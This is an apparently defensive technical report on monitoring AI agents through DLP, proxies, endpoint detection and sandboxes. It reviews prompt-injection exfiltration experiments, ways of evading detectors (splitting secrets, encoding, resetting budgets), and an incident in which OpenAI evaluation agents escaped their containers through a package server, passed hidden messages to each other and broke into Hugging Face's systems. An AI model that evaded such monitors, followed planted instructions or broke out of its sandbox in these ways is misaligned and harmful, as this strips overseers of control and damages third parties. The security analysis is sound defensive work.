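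Exact matching looks for an organisation's actual records. Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes a version in which the organisation converts each value in a customer table into a hash, a code that is very hard to turn back into the original, and uploads only the hashes. When the tool finds something that looks like a Social Security number, it hashes the number and searches the uploaded hashes for a match. It then looks nearby for other values from the table, such as a surname or date of birth. This produces few false alarms, but it misses an encoded number, which no longer looks like a Social Security number and has a different hash.

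To detect contracts and reports, a tool can store a fingerprint of an example document and measure how closely other text resembles it. Microsoft requires the example to contain at least 256 characters. According to Microsoft's *Implement document fingerprinting*, the strictest setting misses any file whose text differs even slightly from the example. A looser threshold catches edited copies but raises more false alarms.

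A DLP tool can identify a confidential file without recognising its text if an employee or an automatic rule has labelled the file as confidential. Trained classifiers estimate from the text what kind of material it is, such as source code. Cloudflare also lets administrators describe a topic in ordinary language, so a rule about a confidential merger can match a prompt that never uses the word "merger". That feature covers prompts to four AI services, including ChatGPT and Claude, but not web requests in general.

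*AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark of privacy leaks between agents, detects leaks with planted markers, patterns with checksums, and a language model that judges whether a text paraphrases private information. In calibration on English text, the judge missed 7.4% of leaks and raised false alarms on fewer than 5% of harmless texts. A false-alarm rate near 5% would be hard to tolerate at a proxy, because an agent that makes 1,000 harmless requests a day could trigger almost 50 false alarms.

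### Where DLP runs

On a laptop, DLP needs its own software, which can check a file before anything encrypts it. Microsoft's *Learn about Endpoint data loss prevention* lists actions the software can record or restrict, such as uploading a sensitive file to a forbidden cloud service. Microsoft's controls on pasting data into outside AI sites apply to sites people open in a browser, but a coding agent often sends text from the command line.

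DLP at a proxy depends on TLS inspection. Cloudflare's product can block a request as it passes. A preview feature from Microsoft receives traffic data from another company's network product and classifies it afterwards. Its records can take up to 30 minutes to appear, so they are useful for an investigation but too late to prevent a leak.

A cloud service can read the data it handles without TLS inspection, and it may be able to identify which agent is acting. In Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing companies' agents, an administrator can name an agent in a DLP policy the same way as an employee. According to Microsoft, the policy can block exchanges between agents and people in email, Teams and shared files. The audit log also covers agents' calls to tools, but Microsoft does not list those calls among the exchanges that DLP can block. The agent gets no notice when DLP blocks something,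 so its owner has to watch for tasks that fail as a result.

### Why agents are harder to check

An agent may summarize a confidential report for a customer, convert a spreadsheet to another format, or compress a folder of logs. These ordinary tasks can all remove what DLP looks for. Microsoft warns that new content from Agent 365 does not inherit the labels of its sources, so a summary of a confidential file starts without a label.

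Agents also put data in places that DLP may not scan. In July 2026 Cloudflare limited its source-code detection to whole files of at least 500 characters, because partial scans had caused too many false alarms. The detection no longer flags code inside a chat message or another document. This change is reasonable for employees who upload files, but agents often send code as text inside a prompt or tool call.

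Looser rules have drawbacks too. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) notes that rewording gets past fixed rules, while models that judge meaning raise more false alarms. It also cites the security company Cyberhaven, which classified 34.8% of the data employees submit to AI tools as sensitive. A rule that blocked all of this sensitive data would stop a lot of everyday work.

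Data that an agent deliberately encodes is even harder to detect. *MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 126 scenarios in which an agent disguised sensitive data. It measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random leak higher than a random harmless case. A detector that used only the output had an AUC of 0.518, barely better than guessing. One that used the model's internal activity reached 0.918, but a company that rents a model through an API normally has no access to that activity.

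### The experiment

Lan and colleagues built a Python assistant that could make web requests. It used qwen2.5:7b, a small open model that they ran on their own machine. The user always asked for a summary of a web page. The assistant automatically fetched the page and put its title, description and text into the model's context, the text that the model works from. The context also contained a fake secret. The page included instructions, presented as a routine step, to send that secret to a server the researchers controlled.

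The researchers put the instructions in four different parts of the page. The assistant reached the page either directly or through redirects, and the instructions asked for the secret either in one request or in four fragments. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

The paper defines these main measures:

- **P(egress)** is the share of runs in which at least one request reached the attacker's server.
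- **The silent attack rate** is the share of successful attacks in which the data left only through network requests and the agent's final answer looked harmless.
- **Leak@k** is the share of runs in which any part of the secret appeared in the first *k* requests.
- **The completion rate** is the share of runs with a split secret in which every fragment arrived.

The attack succeeded in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%. The paper's headline figure of about 0.89 is the rate for pages reached through redirects; for direct links it was 0.88. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server. This confirms that the planted instructions caused the leaks, but those runs can't give a false-alarm rate for DLP because they didn't test DLP rules on an agent's normal requests.

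In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer revealed nothing. A safety filter that reads only the answer would have missed all of these attacks, because the secret left through a different channel, which an egress proxy is positioned to check.

### Splitting the secret

When the instructions were to split the secret, Leak@1 fell 73%, from 0.967 to 0.263. Lan and colleagues conclude that splitting hides a leak from tools that inspect one request at a time. That is plausible, because a fragment of a key may not match any pattern the tools look for, but their numbers are weak evidence for it.

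Leak@3 for the split attacks was 0.158, lower than Leak@1. The paper's definition makes this impossible, because the first three requests include the first one. The definition also counts any fragment as a leak, yet requests reached the server in 77% of these runs and Leak@1 counted a leak in only 26%. Perhaps the counting software failed to recognise most fragments. If so, the 73% drop shows how well the fragments evaded that software, and is weak evidence of how much data got out.

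The paper does not report the completion rate, so it is unclear how often the attacker could have rebuilt the whole secret. Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. At least one request arrived in 185 of the 240 runs that used fragments, compared with 238 of the 240 that used a single request.

### Prompt rules and network rules

The researchers then tested each defence 30 times on one of the 16 combinations, which put the instructions in the page's body and used a direct link and a single request.

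| Defence | Runs with an attempted leak | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| System prompt that forbids following web content | 20 | 20 |
| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
| Both prompt defences | 17 | 17 |
| Domain allowlist | 30 | 0 |
| Rules against suspicious addresses | 25 | 0 |
| Keyword filter | 7 | 0 |
| Entropy check | 0 | 0 |
| All of the above | 0 | 0 |

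More than half of the attacks still worked with the prompt defences in place. The difference between 20 and 17 leaks is small enough to be chance, so the tags may have added no protection.

The allowlist gave the clearest result. The agent tried to leak the secret every time, and the allowlist blocked every request. But the researchers deliberately used a domain that was not on the list, so the requests were almost certain to be blocked. The Cowork attack used an approved domain, so this allowlist would not have stopped it. Lan and colleagues also warn about compromised legitimate sites and redirects from trusted ones. The rules against suspicious addresses are easier to get around, because they partly depend on words in the web address, which the attacker chooses.

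The two DLP rules also let nothing through, but this result is hard to explain. Both inspect a request after the model has written it, so they should block attempts without making them rarer. Instead, attempts fell from 30 to 7 with the keyword filter and to none with the entropy check. The paper suggests that the model sometimes reformatted the secret and avoided random-looking values while the entropy check was on. However, a reformatted secret that passed the keyword filter should have reached the server, and the paper's description of the entropy check does not mention telling the model about it.

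The entropy check blocks values of more than 10 characters that score above 4.0 bits per character. The score is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each distinct character's share of the value. The fake key in the paper's worked example is 20 characters long. Two distinct characters appear three times each and 14 appear once, so the key scores about 3.85 and the rule would have let it through. Something other than the rule may therefore have prevented the leaks, and the result is poor evidence that DLP works.

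The researchers also did not test these rules against split secrets. They base their claim that splitting defeats simple DLP on how such rules work and on the Leak@k figures.

### Results with stronger models

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the setup favoured the attacker. The secret was directly in the context, the system prompt was minimal, and they tested only one small model. They argue that more capable models could be more vulnerable because such models follow instructions and use tools more reliably.

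Nobody appears to have replicated the experiment, but related tests mostly point the other way. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Bad Memory* (2026), which planted instructions in files that agents keep between sessions, found no credential theft in ten trials each with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, but some with older or smaller models. Ten trials cannot rule out a substantial risk, since an attack that works 20% of the time would fail ten times in a row about one time in nine. The stronger models still carried out another planted instruction, to use a tool without authorisation.

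Low attack success rates can depend on how the attacker phrases the request. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), standard attacks succeeded 19.5% of the time against a small Llama model and never against GPT-4o, a larger model that was fairly old by then. When the researchers presented the same leak as a normal part of the task, the most effective versions succeeded every time against GPT-4o. Five of the six models showed a similar gap. The researchers caution that such rates reflect the wordings the testers chose.

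The 88% figure therefore should not be applied to current agents. But an attacker can try many times and change the wording, so network controls are still needed even if the success rate per attempt is low.

### Counting over a whole session

A DLP rule often has a threshold, so a single card number in an email does not raise an alarm. Broadcom, which sells Symantec DLP, gives the example of a rule that is triggered by two card numbers in one email. A user who sends 500 emails with one number each never triggers it. Broadcom says on its support page that versions 15.8 and 16.x cannot add up such leaks over time.

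Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, tested a monitor that adds up small leaks over a conversation. After each of the agent's replies, it estimates how many bits of information about a secret the reply revealed and adds them to a running total. It blocks the reply when the total reaches 10 bits. The test used 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight small leaks. The monitor caught 90% of the conversations, on average at the ninth turn, with no false blocks. A safety classifier that judged each turn separately caught 12%, and a plain text search caught none.

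The conversations the monitor missed ended before the total reached the limit. The estimate cannot exceed about 4.1 bits per turn, so the monitor takes at least three turns to react. Another control has to catch a secret that leaves all at once. The test did not cover data sent in tool calls, which is how the agent in Silent Egress leaked its secret.

A proxy can keep a cruder total by counting the bytes that each session uploads, and pause any session that exceeds its budget so that a person can check it. A smaller budget limits how much data can leak but leads to more checks, as an invented example shows. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 legitimate agent sessions a day. Excluding traffic to the model's provider, 900 upload no more than 20 KB, 90 upload between 20 and 200 KB, nine upload between 200 KB and 2 MB, and one uploads more. Each check takes ten minutes. A hijacked agent tries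 to send out 50,000 customer records of 100 bytes each, or 5 MB.

| Budget per session | Legitimate sessions paused each day | Checking time each day | Records that can leave in one session | Sessions needed for all the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 KB | 100 | About 17 hours | 200 | 250 |
| 200 KB | 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 2,000 | 25 |
| 2 MB | 1 | 10 minutes | 20,000 | 3 |

With a limit of 10 KB per request but no session total, all the records could leave in 500 requests. The session budget prevents this, but it doesn't stop small secrets from leaving. A 40-character access key uses 0.2% of even the smallest budget. Compression would also let more records through than the table shows.

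An attacker may also be able to reset the budget. *Leaks by Installments* (2026) studied a similar problem in a simulation of AI tutors, where students try to obtain a full answer in pieces. With a limit that reset every session, about 33% of these attempts succeeded, however strict the limit was. Keeping a record across sessions reduced this to 24.6% at a moderate limit, and weaker honest students still completed 94% of their work. At a stricter limit, they completed 85.9%. Tutoring is only loosely comparable, but whoever configures an agent's proxy must also choose between a total that an attacker can reset and one that honest users gradually use up.

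A limit on outgoing data disrupts legitimate work less if it varies by destination. Downloading a package requires very little outgoing data, so an administrator can set a tiny budget for the registry, a larger one for the company's own code host, and zero for unlisted hosts. The proxy can also join the values sent to one destination during a session and scan them together. This may reveal a key that the agent sent in pieces, but it fails if the agent encoded them.

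Lan and colleagues also propose, but did not build, a system that marks everything from a web page as tainted and carries the mark through to any tool call that content influences. The system could then block the call even if the data looks harmless. But a language model mixes everything in its context, so a cautious system might have to mark every action after the first web page, including legitimate ones.

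### What a sandbox adds to DLP

If the proxy is the sandbox's only exit, DLP at the proxy can check every request from commands run inside the sandbox. Microsoft's endpoint DLP can't do this for an agent in a Linux virtual machine, such as Cowork's, because the product runs on Windows and macOS.

The sandbox also gives the traffic a session label, so the proxy can count one agent's traffic from the start of a task to its end. On an ordinary laptop, the agent's uploads are mixed with the developer's video calls and file backups, so a 200 KB budget would be useless.

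Credential injection helps even more. If the agent in the Silent Egress test had held only a placeholder key while a gateway held the real one, all 423 successful attacks would have leaked only the useless placeholder.

Placeholders can also work as honeytokens, which are fake credentials used to reveal theft. Chauhan and Revankar calculate that if an agent can see *m* real credentials and *k* fake ones, a thief who takes one at random has a k/(m + k) chance of getting a fake. With one real key and four fakes, that is 80%. If the sandbox contains no real keys, *m* is zero and every stolen key is a fake. The proxy can then raise an alarm whenever a placeholder is bound for the wrong host, although it may miss one that the agent has encoded.

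None of this works for documents that the agent has to read. A placeholder cannot replace a contract that the user wants summarised. The contract's text has to go to the model's provider, so DLP must either allow it or stop the task. If the agent then emails the summary to an approved address, a proxy that never receives the user's prompt cannot distinguish an email the user requested from one caused by a hidden instruction.

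## Endpoint detection: false alarms on the host, no view into the virtual machine

An agent has usually started programs and opened files before its request reaches a proxy, and endpoint detection and response (EDR) records this activity. On an ordinary laptop, agents' everyday work sets off EDR alarms meant for intruders. If the agents work in a virtual machine (VM) instead, EDR on the laptop records almost nothing they do.

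The security company Sophos documented the false alarms in *When AI agents look like attackers* in July 2026. The analysis uses seven days of June 2026 data from customers' Windows computers and covers alerts triggered by programs that Claude Code, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and similar coding agents had started.

### Alerts from ordinary work

The alerts came from behavioural rules, which look for suspicious actions instead of known malicious files. EDR companies need such rules because many intruders use stolen passwords and the computer's own tools. The Hacker News cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike in which 82% of detections in 2025 involved no malware.

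Sophos sorts its rules by the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Of the hits on blocking rules, 56.2% were for credential access (getting at stored passwords and keys) and 28.8% for execution (running code in ways that attackers favour). Another 4.1% came from a protective mode that blocked programs with a low reputation score, none of which appeared malicious.

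Other rules are silent, meaning they record an action without blocking it. The largest categories for these rules were evading defences (38.5%) and command and control (34.0%), which is the traffic between malware and its operator. Sophos attributes these hits to agents' network calls, child processes and style of writing commands.

| Agent | What it did | Why a rule covers this | Sophos' assessment |
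|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with GStack, a popular set of add-on skills | Decrypted the browser's stored login data through PowerShell, a Windows command tool | Password thieves do the same | Almost certainly harmless browser automation |
| Claude Code | Closed the browser, ran a script that read its password store, and listed the logins saved in Windows | Intruders do this to collect passwords | The listing alone would justify calling in an analyst |
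| Codex | Tried to download the Python installer with one built-in Windows tool, then with another | Intruders use both tools to fetch malware | The download came from the real python.org |
| Cursor | Tried to put a script in the folder of programs that run at startup | Malware does this to survive a restart | Purpose unknown |

Codex switched tools after the EDR repeatedly blocked the first one. Sophos says this kind of persistence used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script, but harmless agents now routinely show it too. Another rule, more than five years old, looks for a text-formatting trick that attackers used for disguising PowerShell commands. Agents format their commands in a similar way, and Sophos has adjusted the rule.

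These figures show which rules agents triggered, but not how often an agent triggers one. Sophos counts machines, not alerts, so a machine that triggered a rule 100 times counts the same as one that triggered it once. It does not say how many machines it counted or how many of its customers' computers run agents. The sample may be small. The four rules in the credential-access category have shares of 42.6%, 36.2%, 12.8% and 8.5%, which match 20, 17, 6 and 4 hits out of 47 after rounding. A much larger sample could also produce these percentages.

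The data also comes from one company, one operating system and one week. Sophos says the shift in what counts as normal is "not large yet, but the trend line is clear", though one week of data is too little to establish a trend. Sophos calls the analysis a first pass.

### Process trees and exemptions

Each time a process starts, EDR records its parent (the process that started it), so it can later rebuild the whole chain, known as a process tree. In the GStack case, the chain ran from Claude Code through the bash shell, a browser tool and Node.js to PowerShell.

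A rule can allow or block an action based on the process tree. For example, it might allow a browser to decrypt its own login data but block PowerShell from decrypting the same data. The immediate parent in this case was Node.js, which runs all kinds of JavaScript software, so a rule has to check more than the immediate parent to identify an agent as responsible.

Exempting everything below the agent in the process tree is the easiest way to stop the false alarms, but it would also hide a real theft of the saved logins. If hidden instructions in a web page led Claude Code to steal them, it would start a shell, which would start the same tools in the same order as during browser automation.

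An exemption can also cover more programs than the administrator intended. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026) compared three agents for the security company Sysdig in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*. Codex has its own program file, but Google's Gemini CLI is a script that runs on the computer's shared copy of Node.js. Exempting that copy would also exempt every other program that uses it.

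Sophos recommends adjusting some rules to allow for known agents but leaving others unchanged, such as those against decrypting browser logins, which is risky whatever program does it. The Hacker News suggests limiting an exemption by the agent's process tree, its working folder or the reputation of the site it downloads from. An administrator could combine these conditions so that the EDR lets Codex use the otherwise blocked tool to fetch files from python.org but not from an unknown site. The article advises against exempting any access to stored credentials.

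A case from the security company Elastic shows why an analyst should not close an alert just because it involves an agent. In July 2026, programs running under Claude Code on a developer's Mac logged in to a temporary public web address, with the password visible in the command. They then opened a tunnel that exposed a program on the laptop to the internet, and installed startup items to keep it open. According to Elastic, this could have been a developer managing a private dashboard from elsewhere or something more serious, and the evidence did not settle which. No single rule covered the whole sequence, so the analysts had to piece it together from several alerts over several days.

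The case also exposed a weakness of process trees. One of the tunnel programs first appeared under a shell and later under launchd, the macOS service that starts background programs. Startup items run under launchd even if an agent created them, so a rule that searches the tree for an agent will miss them.

Elastic raises the priority of agents' alerts instead of exempting them. A rule that Elastic (2026) published in February raises an alert to critical, with a risk score of 99 out of 100, if any of the process's ancestors is an AI tool. The rule recognises tools by name, so it would miss an agent whose filename had been changed. It could also match unrelated programs, because some of the names on its list are ordinary words, such as "continue" and "bolt". The rule makes sense if agents' alerts are more likely than others to be real, but if most of them are like Sophos' examples, it puts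 false alarms at the top of the analysts' queue.

### One real alert in 1,001

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an organisation has 500 machines with coding agents, and each machine produces two harmless alerts a week. In the same week, one agent follows a planted instruction and triggers one real alert. Analysts now have 1,001 alerts to check. At ten minutes each, that takes about 167 hours, the work of more than four full-time people.

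Now suppose that a sandbox prevents 90% of the actions behind the harmless alerts. That leaves 100 harmless alerts and the real one. Only one alert in 101 is real, but one person can check them all in about 17 hours, or about half a working week. If the organisation exempts the agents instead, it has no alerts to check but misses the real incident.

This calculation assumes that the real attack still triggers an alert. Even if the sandbox blocks the attack, the EDR should record the attempt, because other agents may encounter the same instruction.

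The 90% figure is an assumption, and Sophos' cases suggest that a sandbox may achieve much less. Those cases all happened on Windows, where Claude Code's sandbox runs only inside WSL2. On other systems, the sandbox by default restricts reading so loosely that a script could still open a browser's password store and trigger a detection rule. Some rules also match a command as soon as it starts, before the sandbox has blocked anything.

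A sandbox could also cause more alerts. Codex tried one download tool after another because the EDR kept blocking it, and a proxy that blocked python.org might have had the same effect. Two changes would prevent false alarms without weakening any detection rule. Installing Python in the sandbox beforehand would remove the reason for the download, and an agent with its own browser profile, containing no saved logins, would have no need to decrypt the developer's saved logins.

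### What EDR records under each kind of isolation

An EDR sensor normally gets its information from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's system calls. The sensor's view of a sandboxed agent therefore depends on which kernel handles the agent's calls.

| Where the agent's code runs | Kernel that handles its system calls | What EDR on the host can record | What it misses |
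|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox, such as Seatbelt or bubblewrap | The host's | Processes, files and connections to the proxy | Which command caused an outside connection |
| Container on a Linux host | The host's | Processes, files and connections, if the sensor supports containers | Sometimes, which container a process belongs to |
| gVisor | Mostly gVisor's own | gVisor's processes and their calls to the host | The confined program's individual actions |
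| Virtual machine | The VM's own | The process that runs the VM, its traffic and changes to shared folders | Processes and private files inside the VM |
| Provider's cloud | The provider's | Local files that an app on the laptop opens for the session | Everything that happens in the cloud |

Hernández and Lo Prete recorded a session in which an agent ran five commands in ten seconds. The developer saw one reply, but the kernel recorded 64 program starts and several outgoing connections. EDR on the host could record all of this if the agent ran in an operating-system sandbox, but none of the program starts if it ran in a VM.

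Even an operating-system sandbox hides some information from the EDR, because the command connects only to the proxy. The EDR records that the command contacted a local port or socket and that the proxy contacted a website. A rule that detects PowerShell or `curl` contacting an unusual domain therefore no longer works unless someone matches the EDR's records with the proxy's log.

Containers are also less visible on many laptops than the table suggests. Linux containers need a Linux kernel, so on Windows and macOS, Docker runs them in a VM, and the host's EDR has no view inside it, as with any other VM.

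gVisor, which Anthropic uses for the code that runs in claude.ai, is somewhere between a container and a VM. It intercepts a program's system calls and handles most of them in its own small kernel, the Sentry. gVisor compares this design to a VM, because the confined program has a kernel to itself. A sensor in the host's kernel cannot follow what the program does. For this reason, as InfoQ (2022) reported, the open-source detection tool Falco did not work with gVisor until engineers from Google and Sysdig connected it to the Sentry through a Unix socket.

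Falco removed its gVisor support in version 0.44.0, released in May 2026, after announcing the change in earlier versions. gVisor can still send a stream of the program's actions, including every system call, to a monitoring process outside the sandbox, as described in its *Runtime Monitoring*. An organisation that relied on Falco now needs another program to receive and analyse that stream.

Hernández and Lo Prete, whose company sells kernel-level monitoring, argue that agents need it because the agents' own code enforces their built-in sandboxes, so a manipulated agent might turn them off. This argument does not fully apply to Claude Code, because the operating system enforces its sandbox. But Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a careless approval can still lead Claude Code to run a command outside the sandbox, and the EDR can record that command on the host. Sysdig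 also has a rule that raises an alert when somebody starts an agent with its safety checks turned off, before the agent has done anything.

### Claude Cowork on the laptop and in the cloud

When Anthropic was preparing Claude Cowork for businesses, security teams at those businesses asked why their EDR could not see inside it. Cowork's VM isolated Claude from the rest of the laptop, which also prevented the EDR from monitoring Claude. The EDR recorded the VM only as what Anthropic calls an "opaque hypervisor process".

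At first, the whole agent ran inside the VM. Anthropic later moved the agent loop, which calls the model and determines the next action, onto the laptop because Cowork became unusable whenever the VM failed to start. It also moved local MCP servers there, partly because they were harder to audit inside the VM.

The change gives EDR a partial view of local sessions. According to Anthropic, the agent loop on the laptop reads and writes files in the connected folders and fetches web pages, while shell commands and any code Claude writes run in the VM. If Claude opens a spreadsheet with its file tool, EDR can record which app opened it. If Claude writes a Python script to convert the spreadsheet, EDR can record that the VM is busy and perhaps that files in the connected folder have changed, but not what the script did.

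If Cowork's VM cannot start, shell commands fail with the message "workspace unavailable", but the file and web tools keep working. Cowork therefore fails closed for the code it runs, unlike a GitLab flow with default settings.

In cloud sessions, now the default, the agent loop and the code run on Anthropic's servers. When a session needs a local file, the Claude app on the laptop opens it. The EDR can record that step, but not what Claude then does with the file on the servers. Anthropic tells organisations whose compliance depends on endpoint visibility to take this into account before they introduce Cowork.

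The VM partly makes up for this loss by putting much of what EDR protects out of the agent's reach. Code in Cowork's VM cannot open the laptop's password store or write to its startup folder, so three of the four cases in Sophos' data could not have happened there in the same form. The shared folder and the permitted network destinations are still at risk, and Cowork's approved-domain leak involved only these two. Host EDR might not have flagged that leak even if it could see inside the VM, because a program that reads files and uploads them to its own maker's service looks ordinary.

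### Four substitutes for the missing view

Suppose that in a local Cowork session, hidden instructions lead Claude to write a script that bundles the contracts in the shared folder and uploads them. Four kinds of record could help supply the information the EDR misses.

| Record | What it would show | When it is available | Can it stop the upload? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry events | That a shell command ran, how long it took and whether it succeeded; the command itself only if an administrator turns this on | When the command finishes | No |
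| Compliance API transcript | The script and whatever output went back to Claude | Usually within minutes, on request | No |
| Sensor inside the VM | The files the script opened and the connections it made | As it happens | Depends on the product |
| Proxy | Destination, time and volume; the content too, if the proxy decrypts it | As the request passes | Yes |

### Activity events

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for exporting logs and similar data. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* lists the events Cowork can export, including prompts, tool calls, approvals and errors. Each event has an identifier for the prompt that led to it, so an analyst can collect everything Claude did in response to one request. EDR cannot provide this link. Niemi describes how Elastic's security team uses these exports from Claude Code and Cowork to detect threats and investigate incidents.

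In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that administrators retrieve the exported logs after the fact, which is "not the same as live monitoring". Its current guide describes the exports as a "real-time stream" that Cowork sends to the customer's collector, the server that receives the events. The system may have changed, or the first description may have been imprecise. With a real-time stream, an alert could quickly follow a command. But Cowork logs a tool's result only when the tool has finished, and the collector cannot stop a process. Each event also covers a whole tool call, so if a script opens 500 files, the stream doesn't list them.

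By default, current versions export only metadata. An analyst can see that Claude ran a shell command but not which one, so they cannot write a rule that detects Claude reading a password file. An administrator can add prompts, replies and tool details through a setting on each device. Anthropic says this setting has separate categories, so an organisation can export commands and file paths without employees' prompts. However, sessions started on the web or in the mobile app export only metadata, whatever the setting.

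For local sessions, the program that exports the events normally runs on the user's laptop and uses its network connection. Malware with enough access to the laptop might therefore be able to block or alter the events. Cowork reads the monitoring settings only when a session starts, so turning on monitoring during an incident doesn't cover sessions already running.

### Session transcripts

Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use the Compliance API to download records of how their staff use Claude. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* still stated that neither the API nor the audit logs captured Cowork. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* later announced a beta version of the API that did. According to Harmonic Security, the audit logs still didn't cover Cowork in mid-September.

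A transcript contains the prompts, Claude's replies, the tool calls and their results. For local sessions, Anthropic records transcripts on its own servers as requests reach the model, so a malicious program on the laptop cannot delete them, which is an advantage over the event stream.

But the recording covers only what passes between the laptop and the model. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* says transcripts show what Claude was asked and what it returned, "not what occurred on the device". In the example, the transcript would include the script, because Claude wrote it. If the script downloaded and ran a second program, the transcript would show that program's actions only if the program printed something that went back to Claude.

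Several other gaps matter in an investigation:

- Anthropic captures local sessions only while the Compliance API is on, as Anthropic's training material points out, so a company that turns it on after an incident gets no transcript of the incident.
- The service shortens each tool input and each text result to 10,000 bytes unless the customer asks for more, up to about 1 MiB. Images and PDFs appear only as placeholders.
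- It excludes Claude Code sessions that run through other companies' clouds, such as Amazon Bedrock, and sessions for which the customer has arranged that Anthropic keeps no data.
- A program that regularly collects new transcripts has to overlap its time windows. If each search begins exactly where the previous one began, it can permanently miss a session whose last activity Anthropic was still indexing.

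Anthropic doesn't mask passwords or personal data in the transcripts and keeps local ones for six years by default. If an agent reads a password file and the contents go to the model, the password also ends up in the transcript and in any copy the company sends to its own log system.

### A sensor inside the virtual machine

Security software can work in a VM if somebody installs a sensor there. Microsoft did this for WSL2, which it admitted had become "a blind spot for security teams" (Microsoft, 2023). The sensor is a plug-in for Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's EDR product. An administrator installs it once on Windows, and it then covers every Linux system running in WSL2. Truesec's *Closing the Visibility Gap with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* says the plug-in can monitor processes, file operations and network activity, as Defender does on Windows itself.

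With the plug-in, a company running Claude Code in WSL2 can have both the sandbox and an EDR record of what happens in it. The plug-in requires WSL version 2.0.7.0 or later, so a company should check its older machines first.

Microsoft makes both WSL2 and Defender, which made the connection easier to build. Anthropic says it deliberately isolated Cowork's VM from host security tools, so a customer cannot count on being able to add a sensor. If Anthropic did allow one, the sensor would need a channel for sending its records out of the VM, and an attacker could try to use that channel too. Malicious code with root access in the VM might also turn the sensor off. gVisor's monitoring process is harder to turn off because it runs outside the sandbox, where the confined program cannot reach it directly.

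### Monitoring at the proxy

Of the four substitutes, only a proxy can reliably stop the upload, because the request has to pass through it. It cannot show which script made the request or which files the script had opened. It also cannot detect harm that involves no network traffic, such as a script deleting or corrupting the contracts.

In a local Cowork session, traffic from the VM still leaves through the laptop's network connection, so a company that routes laptops through its own proxy can log the destinations, though it may not be able to tell the VM's traffic from the user's. Cloud sessions go through Anthropic's proxy, and the architecture overview mentions no proxy log that customers can read.

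Monitoring can itself give data another way out of the VM. If a session runs in the VM and the organisation restricts its traffic, Cowork automatically adds the OpenTelemetry collector's hostname to the allowlist. This is harmless if the company runs the collector on its own server. But if the collector belongs to a logging service whose customers share one hostname, a hijacked agent might be able to send data to an attacker's account there. Putting a private relay with its own hostname in front of the service would avoid this.

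An organisation can run a harmless test to find out what its own tools record. A tester asks the agent to run a small, unusually named script that creates a file and contacts a test server, first on the laptop, then in the VM and then in a cloud session. The tester searches the EDR console, the exported events, the transcripts and the proxy log for the script, the file and the server, to see which of these sources recorded each step and how long each record took to arrive.

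## OpenAI and Hugging Face: an alert that did not stop the agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert about agents in the same evaluation, but on-call staff had advised that the run could continue. In Anthropic's terms, this was misbehaviour by the model, because no outsider had planted an instruction and no user had asked for an attack.

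### The evaluation and its permitted route

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI wanted to measure the limits of its models' abilities, so it turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, but with fewer safeguards than customers get.

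Each run had its own container with no direct internet connection. To install software, the agents were allowed to use JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI ran on its own servers. Artifactory fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies, so the containers never have to contact the registries. Arctic-SWE and Cursor left a similar route open when they closed off their agents' networks. OpenAI's agents got out through flaws in Artifactory.

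Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. No model has ever correctly answered 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other. Agents that kept working on a task they could not solve were more likely to look for another way to get a passing score.

### What each control did

| Date in 2026 | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
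| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after Artifactory had crashed under the agents' traffic | Responders found that agents had administrator access, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the known flaw and removed a shared credential from new runs | Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
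| 8 July | The rebuilt server handled package requests | Agents reached the internet through a different flaw |
| 9 July | Outbound network controls refused an agent's direct connection | The agent got out through Artifactory instead |
| 13 July | Hugging Face responded to the intrusion | The agents lost access to its systems |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool detected unusual calls to identity systems at 12:03 UTC | OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
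| 20 July | Responders compared their evidence with Hugging Face's | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, blocked ExploitGym and cut off access to Artifactory |

In June the monitoring tool worked, and the responders found that agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. They apparently did not find out that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before. OpenAI reports evidence of that access only from the investigation of 5 July.

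The alert was also hard to judge. Scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, much as decrypting a browser's logins was normal for the coding agents in Sophos' data. But using a package server to pass messages was not part of the test. In late May, an internal team had already seen agents doing this and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI says that even in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not realise how significant the messages were.

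### How Hugging Face detected and limited the attack

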